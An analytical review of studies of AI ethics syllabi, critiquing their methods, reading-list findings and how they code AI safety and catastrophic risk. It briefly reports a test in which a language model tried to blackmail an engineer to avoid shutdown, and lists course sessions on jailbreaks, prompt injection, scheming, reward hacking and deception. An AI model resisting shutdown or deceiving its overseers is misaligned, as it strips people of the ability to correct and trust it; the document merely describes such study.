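Javed and colleagues removed the administrative topics and rescaled the other five to add up to 100%. Their figures imply that the administrative topics made up between a third and two-fifths of the text. That is plausible, since many syllabi have pages of rules on attendance and cheating, but the rescaling depends on the topics being labelled correctly. One "administrative" topic has "code", "personal", "identity" and "conduct" among its leading words, which could come from a university's rules for students or from classes on professional codes and online identity.

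The Applications label is doubtful too. The researchers describe this topic as technical work on developing AI systems, and suggest it appeared because they had added courses from outside the United States. But the words "video", "search", "story" and "table" could easily be fragments of the web pages that some syllabi came from.

Bias has no topic of its own and ranks last among the ten leading words under Data security. Garrett and colleagues, by contrast, found that 27 of 31 AI ethics courses covered it. The two results are compatible, because a topic model shows which words cluster together and is a poor measure of how many courses cover a subject. If lawyers, programmers and sociologists all teach about bias, each with their own vocabulary, the word won't belong to any one cluster.

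### Why "ethics" is not one of the topics

The word "ethics" is an extreme case of this. It presumably appears in nearly every syllabus in the collection, so it occurs with "robot" about as readily as with "plagiarism". LDA picks out words that distinguish some documents from others, and "ethics" doesn't. Javed and colleagues give much the same explanation, saying that the method selects discriminating keywords and does not display common ones.

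This explains why there is no ethics topic, but not quite why the word "ethics" is missing from every topic's ten leading words. In the example above, if "ethics" made up a fifth of every syllabus, both topics would give it a probability of about 20%, and it would be near the top of both lists. The researchers removed words such as "the" and "and" before running the model, but "ethics" isn't on their published list of removed words. "Course", "student" and "week" are also missing from the leading words, though they must be among the most common words in any syllabus. A filter for very frequent words, a routine step in preparing text, would explain why all four are missing, but the researchers don't mention using one.

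The absence of an ethics topic does not show that these courses neglect ethics. Very rare subjects also disappear, because a single week in a handful of syllabi contains too few words to form one of only ten topics.

### The Build, Assess, Govern model

Javed and colleagues combined their results into a model of three approaches to teaching AI ethics, which they called BAG:

| | Build | Assess | Govern |
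|---|---|---|---|
| Departments | Computer science | Two or more together | Humanities and law |
| Topics | Responsibility, Applications | Philosophy, Applications | Media & society, Data security |
| Kinds of learning | Create, apply | Evaluate, analyse | Understand, remember |

They argued that universities are training engineers who design systems with little insight into law or society, and lawyers who can see risks but have little practice weighing them against benefits. To fix this, they proposed courses that combine a general module taught across disciplines with one for the student's own profession. Javed and colleagues repeated the claim about silos in a shorter 2023 version of the paper, without new data.

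The claim can be tested against their own breakdown of course content by department:

| Department | Courses | Media & society | Philosophy | Responsibility | Data security | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 71 | 16% | 19% | 23% | 21% | 21% |
| Humanities | 62 | 31% | 18% | 20% | 13% | 18% |
| Two or more | 28 | 17% | 31% | 14% | 15% | 22% |
| Law | 5 | 9% | 17% | 15% | 45% | 15% |

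An even spread would give each topic 20%. In computer science courses, each topic's share was within four percentage points of that. These courses gave as much space to Data security, which belongs to Govern, as to Applications, which belongs to Build. The two Build topics took up 44% of the content, compared with 40% under an even spread. This is poor evidence of a silo, and computer science is the largest group.

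The humanities courses lean towards Media & society, but more than two-thirds of their content was on the other four topics. Only law looks strongly specialised, and its figures are averages of just five courses, all in North America, so one unusual syllabus could change them a lot. The Govern approach depends heavily on those five courses. Humanities departments gave Data security a smaller share than any other group did, but the model lists it as one of their two topics because it puts them in the same column as law.

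The Assess column is odd for a different reason, because two or more departments offered its courses together, which makes them an exception to silos rather than a silo. These 28 courses were 17% of the collection, whereas Raji and colleagues had counted only five shared courses out of 254. The 12 European courses among the 28 explain part of the gap, but the other 16 still make up 14% of the North American courses. The two studies probably defined shared courses differently. One may count a course because two departments list it, while the other may exclude the same course if one person teaches it to one kind of student.

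However, averages can hide specialisation. In individual syllabi, the leading topic typically took up between 41% and 51% of the content after administrative text was removed. Computer science courses might look balanced on average because some are mostly philosophy and others mostly applications. Students on those courses would get a narrow view of AI ethics, but the narrowness wouldn't follow departmental lines in the way the silo argument requires.

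The percentages are also less precise than they look. Javed and colleagues broke down the same syllabi by continent, so the two breakdowns should give about the same average for each topic. For Media & society, the department figures average 22% and the continent figures 26%. The paper doesn't explain this difference, which is larger than the gap between 20% and any figure in the computer science row.

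The third part of the model, on kinds of learning, has the weakest support. The researchers measured it by counting words from lists of verbs, one list for each level of Bloom's taxonomy. The "create" list includes "code", "program", "model" and "network", which are also common nouns in computer science. Unless the software separated verbs from nouns, a syllabus could score for creativity by mentioning neural networks or a degree program. The "remember" list includes "read", "write" and "study", so a humanities syllabus would score for remembering each time it told students to read a chapter. Javed and colleagues concluded that computer scientists focus on solutions, while the humanities and law focus on remembering and basic comprehension. The word lists alone could have produced much of that contrast.

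Even on those counts, humanities and law don't belong together, because each is below average on one of the two levels that supposedly define them both. If departments made no difference, each of the four groups would account for 25% of a level after scaling. Law accounts for 33% of "understand" but only 22% of "remember", while the humanities account for 29% of "remember" and 22% of "understand".

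The study shows that humanities courses give more space to media and society than computing courses do, which modestly supports the view that disciplines teach AI ethics differently. The differences are too small to call "silos".

### A language model in four reviewing roles

Researchers can define categories in advance and have a language model apply them. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* did this with 24 syllabi from 16 American institutions. GPT-4o-mini scored each syllabus from 0 to 3 on 20 criteria, which seven people had developed over ten weeks. The criteria included whether the course covers ways to reduce bias and whether the readings come from people with varied backgrounds. GPT-4o-mini is a small, cheap model that OpenAI released in 2024, so its mistakes are a poor guide to what current models would do.

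The researchers had the model score every syllabus in four roles: an instructor from the same department, the department's chair, a university evaluator and an external evaluator. Real reviewers in these positions have different priorities. The paper states that each prompt set out the role's priorities, constraints and style, but the published prompts differ in little more than the job title. All four ask whether the course promotes scholars from many backgrounds, teaches inclusively and leaves room for critical discussion, and three use almost identical words.

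GPT-4o-mini gave similar, fairly high scores when prompted as an instructor and as an internal evaluator. It gave markedly lower scores when prompted as a departmental chair, especially for the accessibility of resources and the range of perspectives. The researchers inferred that justice may have a lower priority at higher levels of university administration. But no department chairs took part in the study, and the lower scores may reflect a stereotype in the model's training text. The obvious way to find out what chairs value would be to ask some of them to score the same syllabi on the same criteria.

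The paper gives no figure for agreement between the model and human coders. The team tried out the criteria by hand on some syllabi but doesn't report how those scores compared with the model's. There is particular reason to doubt the model's scores on one criterion, which is whether the university has a required template for syllabi. A reviewer who can't tell is supposed to give a zero. The model's scores were consistently high, even though it had only the syllabus and some basic details about the course, which would seldom show whether a template was required.

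The researchers also used the model to count themes across the whole collection. At first it reported more syllabi than the collection contained, and loosely worded prompts produced "many" and "several" instead of numbers. The researchers wrote a stricter prompt and checked the counts by hand before reporting them, which makes the theme counts more trustworthy than the role scores.

Some of the theme counts are broken down by type of university. At predominantly white institutions, fairness and the ethical use of AI were the most common themes and justice the least common. At Hispanic-serving institutions, ethics, fairness and social impact were the most common. At the one historically Black college or university, the main themes were ethics, social impact and community engagement, which the paper connects with the tradition of community activism at such institutions. The connection is plausible,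 but it is based on a single syllabus. The comparison with Hispanic-serving institutions isn't much stronger, since the sample includes only two.

Other results depend on how literally the themes are read. Justice was among the rarest themes in the collection, but 14 of the 24 courses had "justice elements", presumably because teachers covered the subject without using the word. The model found ethics in only 8 of the 18 graduate courses, although the researchers had built the collection by searching for courses on fairness and ethics. For undergraduate courses, the paper reports ethics in two of six courses in one place and in 50% in another. Ethics was more common in graduate courses than in undergraduate ones if the correct number is two, but less common if it is three.

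### Coding tens of thousands of syllabi

All of these collections are small enough for people to analyse by hand. Two studies on other subjects show what automated analysis can now do. *How Instructors Regulate AI in College* (Chirikov, 2026) examined teachers' rules on whether students may use AI for coursework. According to Times Higher Education's *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds* (2026), a language model coded 31,692 syllabi from one Texas university, which would have taken a person about 3,000 hours. That collection is about 190 times the size of Javed and colleagues'. It also doesn't rely on volunteers, because Texas law requires public universities to post undergraduate syllabi online.

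Nobody can read everything the model has coded at that scale, so researchers need another way to check the codes. One option is to test whether they predict something they should. Chirikov had the model list the tasks in each syllabus, such as "write essay", and calculated the share that involved writing or programming, the tasks that AI does best. In a second paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (2026), Chirikov defends this measure on the grounds that it strongly predicted which courses had rules on AI by 2025, which random codes would not have done. But a measure can predict well and still contain many individual errors, and the prediction might come partly from differences between disciplines, if humanities teachers both set more essays and write more rules.

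A more direct check is to compare the model's coding with people's. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to code 36,357 syllabi from a university in the American Midwest and estimate how much of each course's final grade came from work that students could hand over to AI, such as take-home essays. Two trained people coded each of 525 syllabi and settled their disagreements. The model's scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about six percentage points of the final grade. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues contrast this comparison with the validation of Chirikov's task measure, which they describe as done through spot checks.

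Their encouraging result doesn't carry over to ethics content, because many syllabi state grade weights as numbers, whereas deciding whether a class on facial recognition is about privacy or bias takes interpretation. Researchers who want to code ethics topics by machine would need their own sample of syllabi coded by people, as well as a suitable collection to analyse. The Midwestern archive is voluntary and leaves out several of the university's largest programmes, including computer science.

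Rare topics need the most care. Suppose that 600 out of 30,000 syllabi, or 2%, cover AI safety. A model finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

| | Syllabi | Flagged by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cover AI safety | 600 | 540 |
| Do not cover it | 29,400 | 588 |
| Total | 30,000 | 1,128 |

The model classifies about 98% of the syllabi correctly, but more than half of those it flags have nothing on safety. The reported share would be 3.8%, nearly double the true share. People can correct this with fairly little work by reading all 1,128 flagged syllabi, and then a random sample of the rest to estimate how many the model missed. Reading the flagged syllabi would take a little over 100 hours at the pace implied by the Texas estimate.

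## Books, articles and cases that recur in reading lists

Topic labels such as "bias" don't show which texts students read, and many syllabi list no readings. Open Syllabus, a non-profit organisation that has collected 21 million English-language syllabi in all subjects, estimates that about half of them contain assigned readings. The share seems lower for ethics taught inside technical courses. The technical courses in Garrett and colleagues' study typically listed no readings, and few of the Indian courses that covered AI ethics listed any readings on ethics. The evidence on readings therefore comes mostly from standalone courses in the United States.

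Fiesler and her co-authors found that technology ethics courses seldom used textbooks and more often combined books, academic papers and news stories. The fast.ai *Syllabus*, from around 2020, is an extreme example. Its six lessons have 27 required items, none of which is a book.

### News stories and recurring cases

Among the standalone AI ethics courses whose reading lists Garrett and colleagues could see, most assigned news articles. The paper cites 18 sources, all dated between 2012 and 2018, to illustrate what standalone courses covered. Fourteen are from newspapers, magazines or news websites, though some may be the researchers' own examples rather than assigned readings.

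Three cases were common in classes on bias. In 2015 Google's photo software labelled black people as gorillas, and in 2017 Stanford researchers tried to predict people's sexuality from photos of their faces. The third case is COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. COMPAS's developer replied that a given score meant roughly the same risk for both groups. Both claims were broadly right, and researchers later showed that an imperfect score can't be fair in both senses when the groups reoffend at different rates. COMPAS is unusually useful for teaching because students can start from a news story and end with a mathematical result.

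Facebook was another frequent subject. Students read about its "people you may know" feature, which had recommended a mental health practitioner's patients to one another, and about the firm Cambridge Analytica, which obtained millions of users' profiles. Garrett and colleagues suggest that such stories work because students may use the platform themselves. Because the stories rely on this familiarity, they date quickly, and a teacher who reuses a 2018 reading list can't assume a new class will know or care about the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

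Raji and colleagues also found that courses across all departments assigned news and video. Popular examples included "Machine Bias", ProPublica's article on COMPAS, and "Humans Need Not Apply", a short film about automation by the YouTube producer CGP Grey. COMPAS is therefore prominent in both studies, but they drew partly on the same crowd-sourced list, and neither reports how many courses used COMPAS.

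Counting titles can understate how much courses have in common. On COMPAS, Garrett and colleagues cite ProPublica's account of the methods behind its analysis, while Raji and colleagues cite ProPublica's main article. If one teacher assigned the first and another assigned the second, they would teach the same case with no reading in common.

### How often courses share a book

*A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* is the only one of these studies to count individual books. The table lists the most common main readings in its 24 syllabi.

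| Main reading | Authors | Courses (of 24) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Weapons of Math Destruction* | Cathy O'Neil | 4 | 17% |
| *Fairness and Machine Learning* | Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan | 3 | 13% |
| *Trustworthy Machine Learning* | Kush Varshney | 2 | 8% |

O'Neil's book is a popular account of the harm that scoring systems do in areas such as hiring and policing. The other two are technical textbooks.

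These numbers are low for the most popular books in a collection, and missing reading lists can't explain them, because the researchers kept only syllabi that stated the required resources. The 24 courses can be paired in 276 ways, and at most 10 of those pairs, or about 4%, had one of these main readings in common. The book used in four courses accounts for six pairs, the one used in three accounts for three, and the one used in two accounts for one.

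The counts leave out supplementary and weekly readings, so more students probably encountered O'Neil's work than the table suggests. A computer science course at Grinnell College in Iowa, for example, assigned separate chapters of her book. Its page *Reading for Monday September 25th* lists them alongside a chapter of *Invisible Women* (on data that ignores women), an article by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and a news story about predictive policing. The count for *Fairness and Machine Learning*, however, may be higher than it would be in AI ethics courses generally, because the researchers searched for syllabi using phrases such as "ML fairness".

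Mittal and colleagues found that most Indian courses with some AI ethics content relied on general textbooks such as *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* and *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*. At most seven of the 75 courses listed anything specifically on ethics. If those seven included the five courses devoted to AI ethics, at most two of the 70 technical courses did. The ethics titles the paper names include Mark Coeckelbergh's *AI Ethics*, Virginia Dignum's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* and *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*. None of the paper's examples appears in the table above.

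A course without a dedicated ethics book may still have assigned reading on ethics. The edition of *A Modern Approach* that Mittal and colleagues cite has a section on the ethics and risks of developing AI, which a teacher could assign without listing it separately.

Mittal and colleagues attribute the lack of widely used materials to uncertainty about what is core to AI ethics and a shortage of good resources. They want new textbooks and teaching guides, and note that dedicated textbooks helped bring accessibility into computing courses. New materials could well help teachers who doubt their knowledge of ethics. But most of the Indian courses gave the subject a single session, and few teachers would ask students to buy a book for that. Short case studies with discussion questions, which Mittal and colleagues also call for, might be more useful to teachers of these courses.

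### Testing the claim of siloed citations

Raji and colleagues argued that disciplines exclude one another partly through what they assign. They reported that humanities and social science courses rarely included textbooks or articles by computer scientists, and they listed the works that were most common on each side:

| Humanities and social science courses | Computer science courses |
|---|---|
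| *Digital Community, Digital Citizen* (Jason Ohler) | *Ethics for the Information Age* (Michael J. Quinn) |
| *Algorithms of Oppression* (Safiya Umoja Noble) | *Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom) |
| *Automating Inequality* (Virginia Eubanks) | *A Gift of Fire* (Sara Baase and Timothy Henry) |
| *Digital Media Ethics* (Charles Ess) | |

In their view, the split reflects two ideas of what the problem is. The humanities readings focus on the people who make decisions about algorithms and the people affected by them, while the computing readings mostly treat ethics as a matter of engineers' responsibility or of keeping systems under control.

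The paper doesn't include the number of courses that assigned each book, so "most often" could mean 20 courses or three. If the numbers are small, a divide between departments could appear by chance. For example, if about a third of the 84 syllabi came from computer science, as in the full list, a book chosen by four teachers without regard to their department would be absent from every computer science syllabus about one time in five. Chance is less likely to explain a pattern across several books, but settling the question would require counts by department.

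The paper's grouping of authors is also doubtful. It places Bostrom among authors with "a CS background or academic CS affiliations". According to Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae*, he has a doctorate in philosophy from the London School of Economics and was a professor in Oxford's philosophy faculty from 2008 to 2024. The title page of *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) lists the philosophy post. He has some technical training, since AI was one of four subjects in his first degree and he wrote a master's thesis in computational neuroscience. But Raji and colleagues assigned authors to the humanities and social sciences if they worked or had studied in such a department. Bostrom meets both criteria, so one of the three leading books in computer science courses was by a philosopher.

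Raji and colleagues themselves mention two more popular books that computer scientists didn't write, apparently also from computing courses. A mathematician wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, and Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT's business school wrote *The Second Machine Age*. Computer scientists therefore wrote only two of the five popular books. Another two came from the humanities and social sciences, with which the paper groups business.

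The lists better support a narrower claim, that computer science teachers may read outside their field but prefer authors who argue in a familiar way. Raji and colleagues describe the two extra books as favouring an analytical or economic approach, and the five books include neither Noble's study of racism in search engines nor Eubanks's book on automated welfare systems. The lists are also consistent with the claim about the other direction, since all four books in the humanities column are by authors outside computer science.

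Some courses cross this divide. Philosophy students at the University of Florida worked through *Superintelligence* (*Philosophy of AI Syllabus*, 2021), and another philosophy course there was to include readings from economics and computer science (*Ethics, Data, and Technology*, 2023). Conversely, a computer science course at the University of Washington (*Computer Ethics*, 2026) assigned part of *Artificial Unintelligence*, by the journalism professor Meredith Broussard, and suggested a paper on the economic history of telephone operators. The course page *Algorithms and Social Justice* lists Noble, Eubanks and O'Neil among the main authors for a course that includes programming notebooks.

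These examples can't show how common such mixing is. Most are later than the survey, so reading lists may have broadened since. Finding out would require counts from a new sample.

Raji and colleagues also found few if any textbooks by co-authors from different disciplines. At least one has since become fairly popular. *Fairness and Machine Learning*, published in print in 2023, is by two computer scientists and Barocas, whose doctorate is in media and communication. Interdisciplinary teams had already written articles, such as "Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms", a 2019 law journal article by a computer scientist, two economists and a legal scholar. A 2024 computer science course at the University of Waterloo in Canada assigned it.

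### What Open Syllabus could add

None of the studies of readings described here used Open Syllabus, although it could test the claim that citations are siloed on a much larger scale. Its software looks for citations in each syllabus and matches them to library catalogues. A title counts once per syllabus, and optional readings count the same as required ones. The organisation also sorts syllabi into 62 fields and maps which titles teachers assign together. Researchers could therefore check what share of the courses assigning Noble were in computer science, and whether any of them also assigned Quinn.

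A book's total count would be less useful because it would include every kind of course. A library science class on search engines could assign *Algorithms of Oppression* without being an AI ethics course, so researchers would first have to pick out the AI ethics syllabi. Open Syllabus estimates that its collection covers around 6% of the American curriculum in recent years, and it doesn't know how representative that is. It also can't weight courses by enrolment, so a seminar of ten counts as much as a lecture course of 500.

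Some of the readings in this section would be especially hard to count. The software identifies works by title and author, so it has trouble with textbooks whose authors change between editions, such as *A Gift of Fire*, whose earlier editions Baase wrote alone. It also misses films that teachers cite by title and date, which could affect the count for "Humans Need Not Apply".

A book's age also affects how many syllabi it appears on. In EdSurge's *Diving Deeper Into What 6 Million Syllabi Say About Higher Education* (2019), the interviewer noted that most of the popular authors in the database were dead or retired, apparently because a book takes a long time to spread across many syllabi. *A Gift of Fire* first appeared in the 1990s, while Noble's and Eubanks's books came out in 2018. A higher total for Baase could simply reflect the two extra decades teachers have had to assign her book,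 so researchers should compare courses from the same years.

### A few frequent titles

The studies contain no evidence of a canon in AI ethics, meaning a set of works that most teachers of the subject assign. The highest count for any book is 4 of 24 courses. Those courses weren't a random sample, but even if they were, the true share would probably lie between 7% and 36%. *Weapons of Math Destruction* is the only ethics book listed as frequent in more than one study. There is stronger evidence that COMPAS is standard material, at least in American courses from before 2020.

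Scattered reading lists are common in other subjects too. Nearly half of the 933,000 works then in the Open Syllabus database appeared on only one syllabus, but Plato's *Republic* appeared on 3,500, according to an article from the project reposted by The Living Library. Established subjects can have a few standard works along with thousands of rarely assigned ones, as AI does with *A Modern Approach*.

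Teachers of AI ethics were still looking for example syllabi in late 2024. A reader of the philosophy news site Daily Nous asked for a public thread of them to help people who wanted to start teaching the subject. The site posted *Philosophy of AI / AI Ethics Syllabi, Lessons, Readings* (2024), seven years after Fiesler started her spreadsheet for much the same purpose. A philosopher planning a course on logic or Plato would have had little need to ask for examples, though this is only one request, and the reader may not have known about the spreadsheet.

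## How safety and catastrophic risk appear in the syllabus studies

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which argues that people could lose control of a machine much more intelligent than themselves, was one of the most common books in the computer science syllabi that Raji and colleagues read. At least some ethics teachers were therefore covering catastrophic risk by 2021, but it is much harder to tell how many. Among the main syllabus studies, only the Indian one has a category with "safety" in its name, and that category is mostly about reliability. The other studies spread the subject across headings such as philosophy, robots and the future.

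### Where each study puts the subject

Fiesler and her co-authors had no safety category. Their "AI and robots" category included autonomous weapons and was counted in 27 syllabi, so at most 27 were recorded as covering those weapons. The count doesn't cover other dangers.

Garrett and colleagues studied 31 AI ethics courses and divided safety and catastrophic risk among three topics. Autonomous weapons came under automation and robots (22 courses). Superintelligence and the singularity, a hypothetical point at which technology advances too fast for people to follow, came under "Future of AI" (8 courses). The possibility that AI threatens human existence came under philosophy and morality (14 courses).

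These numbers don't show how many courses covered catastrophic risk. "Future of AI" also included the future of jobs, and many schedules used the word "future" without further detail. The philosophy category included human dignity and the meaning of life. As many as 22 of the 31 courses could have discussed catastrophic risk under these headings if no course fell under both, but the true number might be two or three. One example in the paper is the 2017 dispute between Elon Musk, who wanted governments to regulate AI proactively, and Mark Zuckerberg, who considered Musk's fears harmful. A class on that dispute would introduce students to the idea of catastrophic risk, but not necessarily to any technical reason for expecting it.

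Raji and colleagues didn't code topics, so their only evidence on catastrophic risk is a mention of one book, *Superintelligence*, without a count of the courses that assign it. A teacher may assign only one chapter, or assign the book in order to criticise it. Raji and colleagues also write that AI ethics teaching often emphasises care in building robust systems, and their examples of engineering carelessness include the Chevrolet Corvair, a 1960 car with dangerous steering. Teaching engineers to prevent such accidents is AI safety in its everyday sense, but the paper doesn't report how many courses did it.

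None of the ten topics in Javed and colleagues' model is about safety. The leading words of their "Philosophy" topic include "human", "machine", "future" and "robot". They suggest that teachers may have been discussing machines that surpass people (citing Bostrom), how to program ethics into machines, or the use of robots for work, elder care and war. The word list can't show which explanation is right. "Security" is a leading word in another topic, but the researchers connect it with cybercrime and data management.

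Mittal and colleagues found "AI safety and robustness" in 12 (16%) of the 75 Indian courses with some AI ethics. The category covers reliability and adversarial robustness (a system's ability to keep working when someone deliberately feeds it misleading inputs). It also includes safe reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error without dangerous mistakes) and some new risks from language models. The researchers put value misalignment, the item closest to loss of control, under concerns specific to generative AI, a category that 8 courses covered. They mention weapons when describing the bias category.

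Mittal and colleagues' background section cites a test in which a language model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and a Californian report that warned of biological and nuclear risks. However, their table of results has no row for such dangers.

In the 24 syllabi that Hooper studied, 9 of 285 topics (3.2%) came under "Beyond the Horizon". The codebook's signal words for this category are "the singularity" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can). The codebook excludes purely hypothetical scenarios from "Here and Now", and excludes speculation about future risks from "Practical Guidance" unless it comes with recommendations. Catastrophic risk therefore counts as "Beyond the Horizon" only if the teacher treats it as distant or hypothetical. Some of the nine topics may also have been about something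 else, such as merging humans with machines. The actual share of topics about catastrophic risk could therefore be higher or lower than 3.2%.

Hooper seems to think a full course should include catastrophic risk. The paper ends with a checklist for teachers that lists superintelligence, existential risk and long-term governance.

### One class under four codebooks

Suppose an AI ethics course has a class called "Risks from advanced AI", and the schedule lists three topics for it:

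- **Misaligned goals:** how an AI system could come to pursue aims that its designers never intended.
- **Dangerous-capability tests:** how developers check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.
- **Misuse of language models:** how people use chatbots to produce propaganda.

A safety teacher would see these three topics as parts of one subject. The table shows which category each topic would probably fall under in the four studies that coded topics by hand.

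| Study | Misaligned goals | Dangerous-capability tests | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiesler and colleagues | AI and algorithms | AI and algorithms | Civic responsibility and misinformation |
| Garrett and colleagues | Future of AI, or philosophy | Law and policy | Consequences of algorithms |
| Mittal and colleagues | Generative AI concerns | AI safety and robustness | Generative AI concerns |
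| Hooper | Beyond the Horizon, or Here and Now | Practical Guidance | Here and Now |

Some of these choices are debatable. In Hooper's scheme, misaligned goals would go under Beyond the Horizon if the teacher talked about AGI, but under Here and Now if the example was a chatbot that students already use. The tests fit Practical Guidance because Hooper's checklist puts risk assessment there. In Garrett and colleagues' scheme, the tests fit law and policy only if the teacher presents them as a matter of regulation. Otherwise the coders might have needed a new category, and they left out any new category found in fewer than five syllabi, so four of the 31 courses (13%) could have taught such tests without the subject appearing in the results.

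Only Mittal and colleagues' scheme would count any of the class's three topics as safety, and it would count just one. The topic model would produce no safety topic because words like "misaligned" would be too rare to form one, while "human", "machine" and "future" would slightly raise the syllabus's share of Philosophy. Raji and colleagues' survey would include the class only if the teacher assigned a book that was popular elsewhere.

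The teacher's wording also affects how a class is classified. If the schedule listed only "AI safety", Mittal and colleagues would presumably count the whole class as safety, Garrett and colleagues might choose "Future of AI", and Hooper might choose Practical Guidance, whose signal words include "security" and other positive principles.

### Why the percentages cannot be averaged

It is tempting to combine the three figures closest to the subject: 26% for the future of AI, 16% for AI safety and robustness, and 3.2% for Beyond the Horizon. Their average is about 15%, but that number has no meaning, because the three figures measure different things:

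| Figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | Courses with a topic on AI's future | 31 standalone AI ethics courses |
| 16% | Courses with a topic on safety or robustness | 75 computing courses with some AI ethics |
| 3.2% | Topics about hypothetical future AI | 285 topics in 24 AI ethics courses |

The last figure looks far lower than the first mainly because it is a share of topics rather than courses. Hooper's 24 syllabi had about 12 topics each, so if every course had included exactly one topic on AGI, those would still have made up only 24 of 285 topics, or 8%. The nine topics under Beyond the Horizon could have come from one to nine courses. Nine courses would be 38% of the 24, which is higher than Garrett and colleagues' 26%.

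If Garrett and colleagues' 31 courses had each listed 12 topics, and the eight courses with a class on AI's future had each listed one such topic, Hooper's method would have given 2% instead of 26%. So the drop from 26% to 3.2% is not evidence that AI ethics teachers lost interest in the long term between 2019 and 2025, and their interest may even have grown.

Mittal and colleagues treated safety and security as one of the signs that a course included AI ethics. A machine learning course could therefore qualify because of a lecture on adversarial robustness, and including such courses would raise safety's share of the 75 courses, which was 16%. Garrett and colleagues started from courses that were mainly about ethics, where such a lecture would be unusual. Adding the courses in Mittal and colleagues' generative AI category brings the total to between 12 and 20 of the 75, depending on the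 overlap, but some of these may have taught only misinformation and reliability.

### A review of nine offerings

None of these studies sampled courses on AI safety itself. Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026) came closer in *Beyond Prompting*, which reviews public syllabi and course pages before describing their own safety course in Japan. They compared the level, orientation, assessment and amount of technical safety practice in nine offerings, three from Japan and six from the United States and elsewhere. Technical practice included attacking a model to find its weaknesses and repeating published experiments.

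Tan and colleagues found three common elements in the university courses outside Japan: how AI models work, safety concepts such as robustness and alignment, and practice in designing tests or analysing failures. The Japanese courses concentrated more on ethics and general knowledge of AI. They concluded that Japan had relatively few courses linking technical knowledge to safety analysis.

Their comparison can't establish this, because they mostly compared safety courses abroad with ethics courses in Japan. Stanford's "Introduction to AI Safety" naturally has more technical safety practice than the University of Tokyo's "AI and Social Justice". One of the three Japanese entries is a non-credit seminar series. A fair comparison would require searching for safety courses in both places, or including every AI course at a similar set of universities.

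The ratings are also inconsistent. Tan and colleagues write that all the entries outside Japan have at least partial technical practice, but their table rates two of the six as "Limited". One of these is Princeton's safety seminar, which they describe as including coding projects based on technical safety papers. They call their review "illustrative rather than exhaustive" and don't count how many offerings cover each topic. The review is useful as a description of some well-known courses, but it can't show what share of safety courses teach catastrophic risk.

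### What a study of safety courses would have to code

Two courses with detailed public accounts show how difficult such a study would be. Neither is necessarily typical.

Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), "AI Safety", is a graduate course taught by the computer scientist Boaz Barak. While planning it, Barak wrote in a post, *Call for suggestions*, that he hoped to cover malfunction, misuse, social upheaval, arms races, surveillance, bias, misalignment and loss of control. The published schedule has 13 sessions. Sessions such as those on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on scheming and deception by models would be unusual in an ethics course, but others, like those on economic impacts, content policies, and military and surveillance uses, would fit easily into one. No session title mentions bias, although it was on Barak's list.

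The titles don't include "catastrophic" or "existential" either, but Barak lists catastrophic risks among the course's policy topics in *learnings from ai safety course so far*. A researcher who searched only the titles for those words would miss the subject, even in a course devoted to AI safety.

The researcher would also have to decide which sessions count. A narrow definition might include only the sessions on scheming and on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. A broader definition could add the session on military uses, because it covers the risk of escalation between countries, and the final session on possible futures. This would raise the share from 2 of 13 sessions to 4 of 13.

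A codebook for such courses could start from the five types of AI failure in *AI Governance in Higher Education* (Weuts, Bleher and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a semester course on governing AI. In each type the fault lies in a different place: the data, the goals, the optimisation (how well a system's learning carries over to new situations), the human use or the oversight. The table applies these types to five of the Harvard sessions and adds a question about scale.

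| Harvard session | Type of failure | Could the harm be catastrophic? |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and prompt injection | Oversight, which includes attacks | Depends on what the model can do |
| Scheming, reward hacking and deception | Goals and oversight | Yes |
| Military and surveillance uses | Human use | Yes, through escalation |
| Recursive self-improvement | No clear fit | Yes |
| Economic impacts | No clear fit | Needs a rule |

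The last two sessions fit the scheme poorly because the harm they cover can happen without anything failing. An AI system that does office work as intended could put many people out of work. Mass unemployment would harm a whole society, so coders would need a rule on whether to count it as catastrophic risk. The scheme also needs the separate question about scale, because the same fault can cause small or large harm. A badly chosen goal might make a chatbot flatter its users or lead a much more capable system to resist being switched off.

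Harvard's syllabus also shows why coders can't rely on one part of a document. Its schedule lists regulation, standards and audits under the title "Emotional Reliance and Persuasion", though these topics seem to belong to a different session. Depending on whether coders went by the title or the list, they would record a class on how chatbots affect people or one on law and policy. Nobody could code the assessment from the syllabus, because the staff were to decide on assignments later.

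Researchers might also want to record who speaks, which a study of topics alone would miss. The Harvard schedule names ten guest lecturers. Eight worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and the other two for organisations that research AI safety. Barak also works part-time at OpenAI, which the syllabus discloses as a potential conflict of interest. Company researchers can explain how their models are trained and tested better than almost anyone, but students may hear less from people who think these companies shouldn't be building such systems. Barak writes of trying to ensure a range of speakers.

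Tan and colleagues describe a course with different priorities, taught to 35 students at a private science and engineering university in Japan in seven weekly blocks of three and a half hours. The first two weeks covered machine learning. Students then studied alignment, including whether the goal set for a system is the right one (outer alignment) and whether the trained system actually pursues it (inner alignment). The sixth week included governance and AGI, and students presented their projects in the seventh. The course involved no programming.

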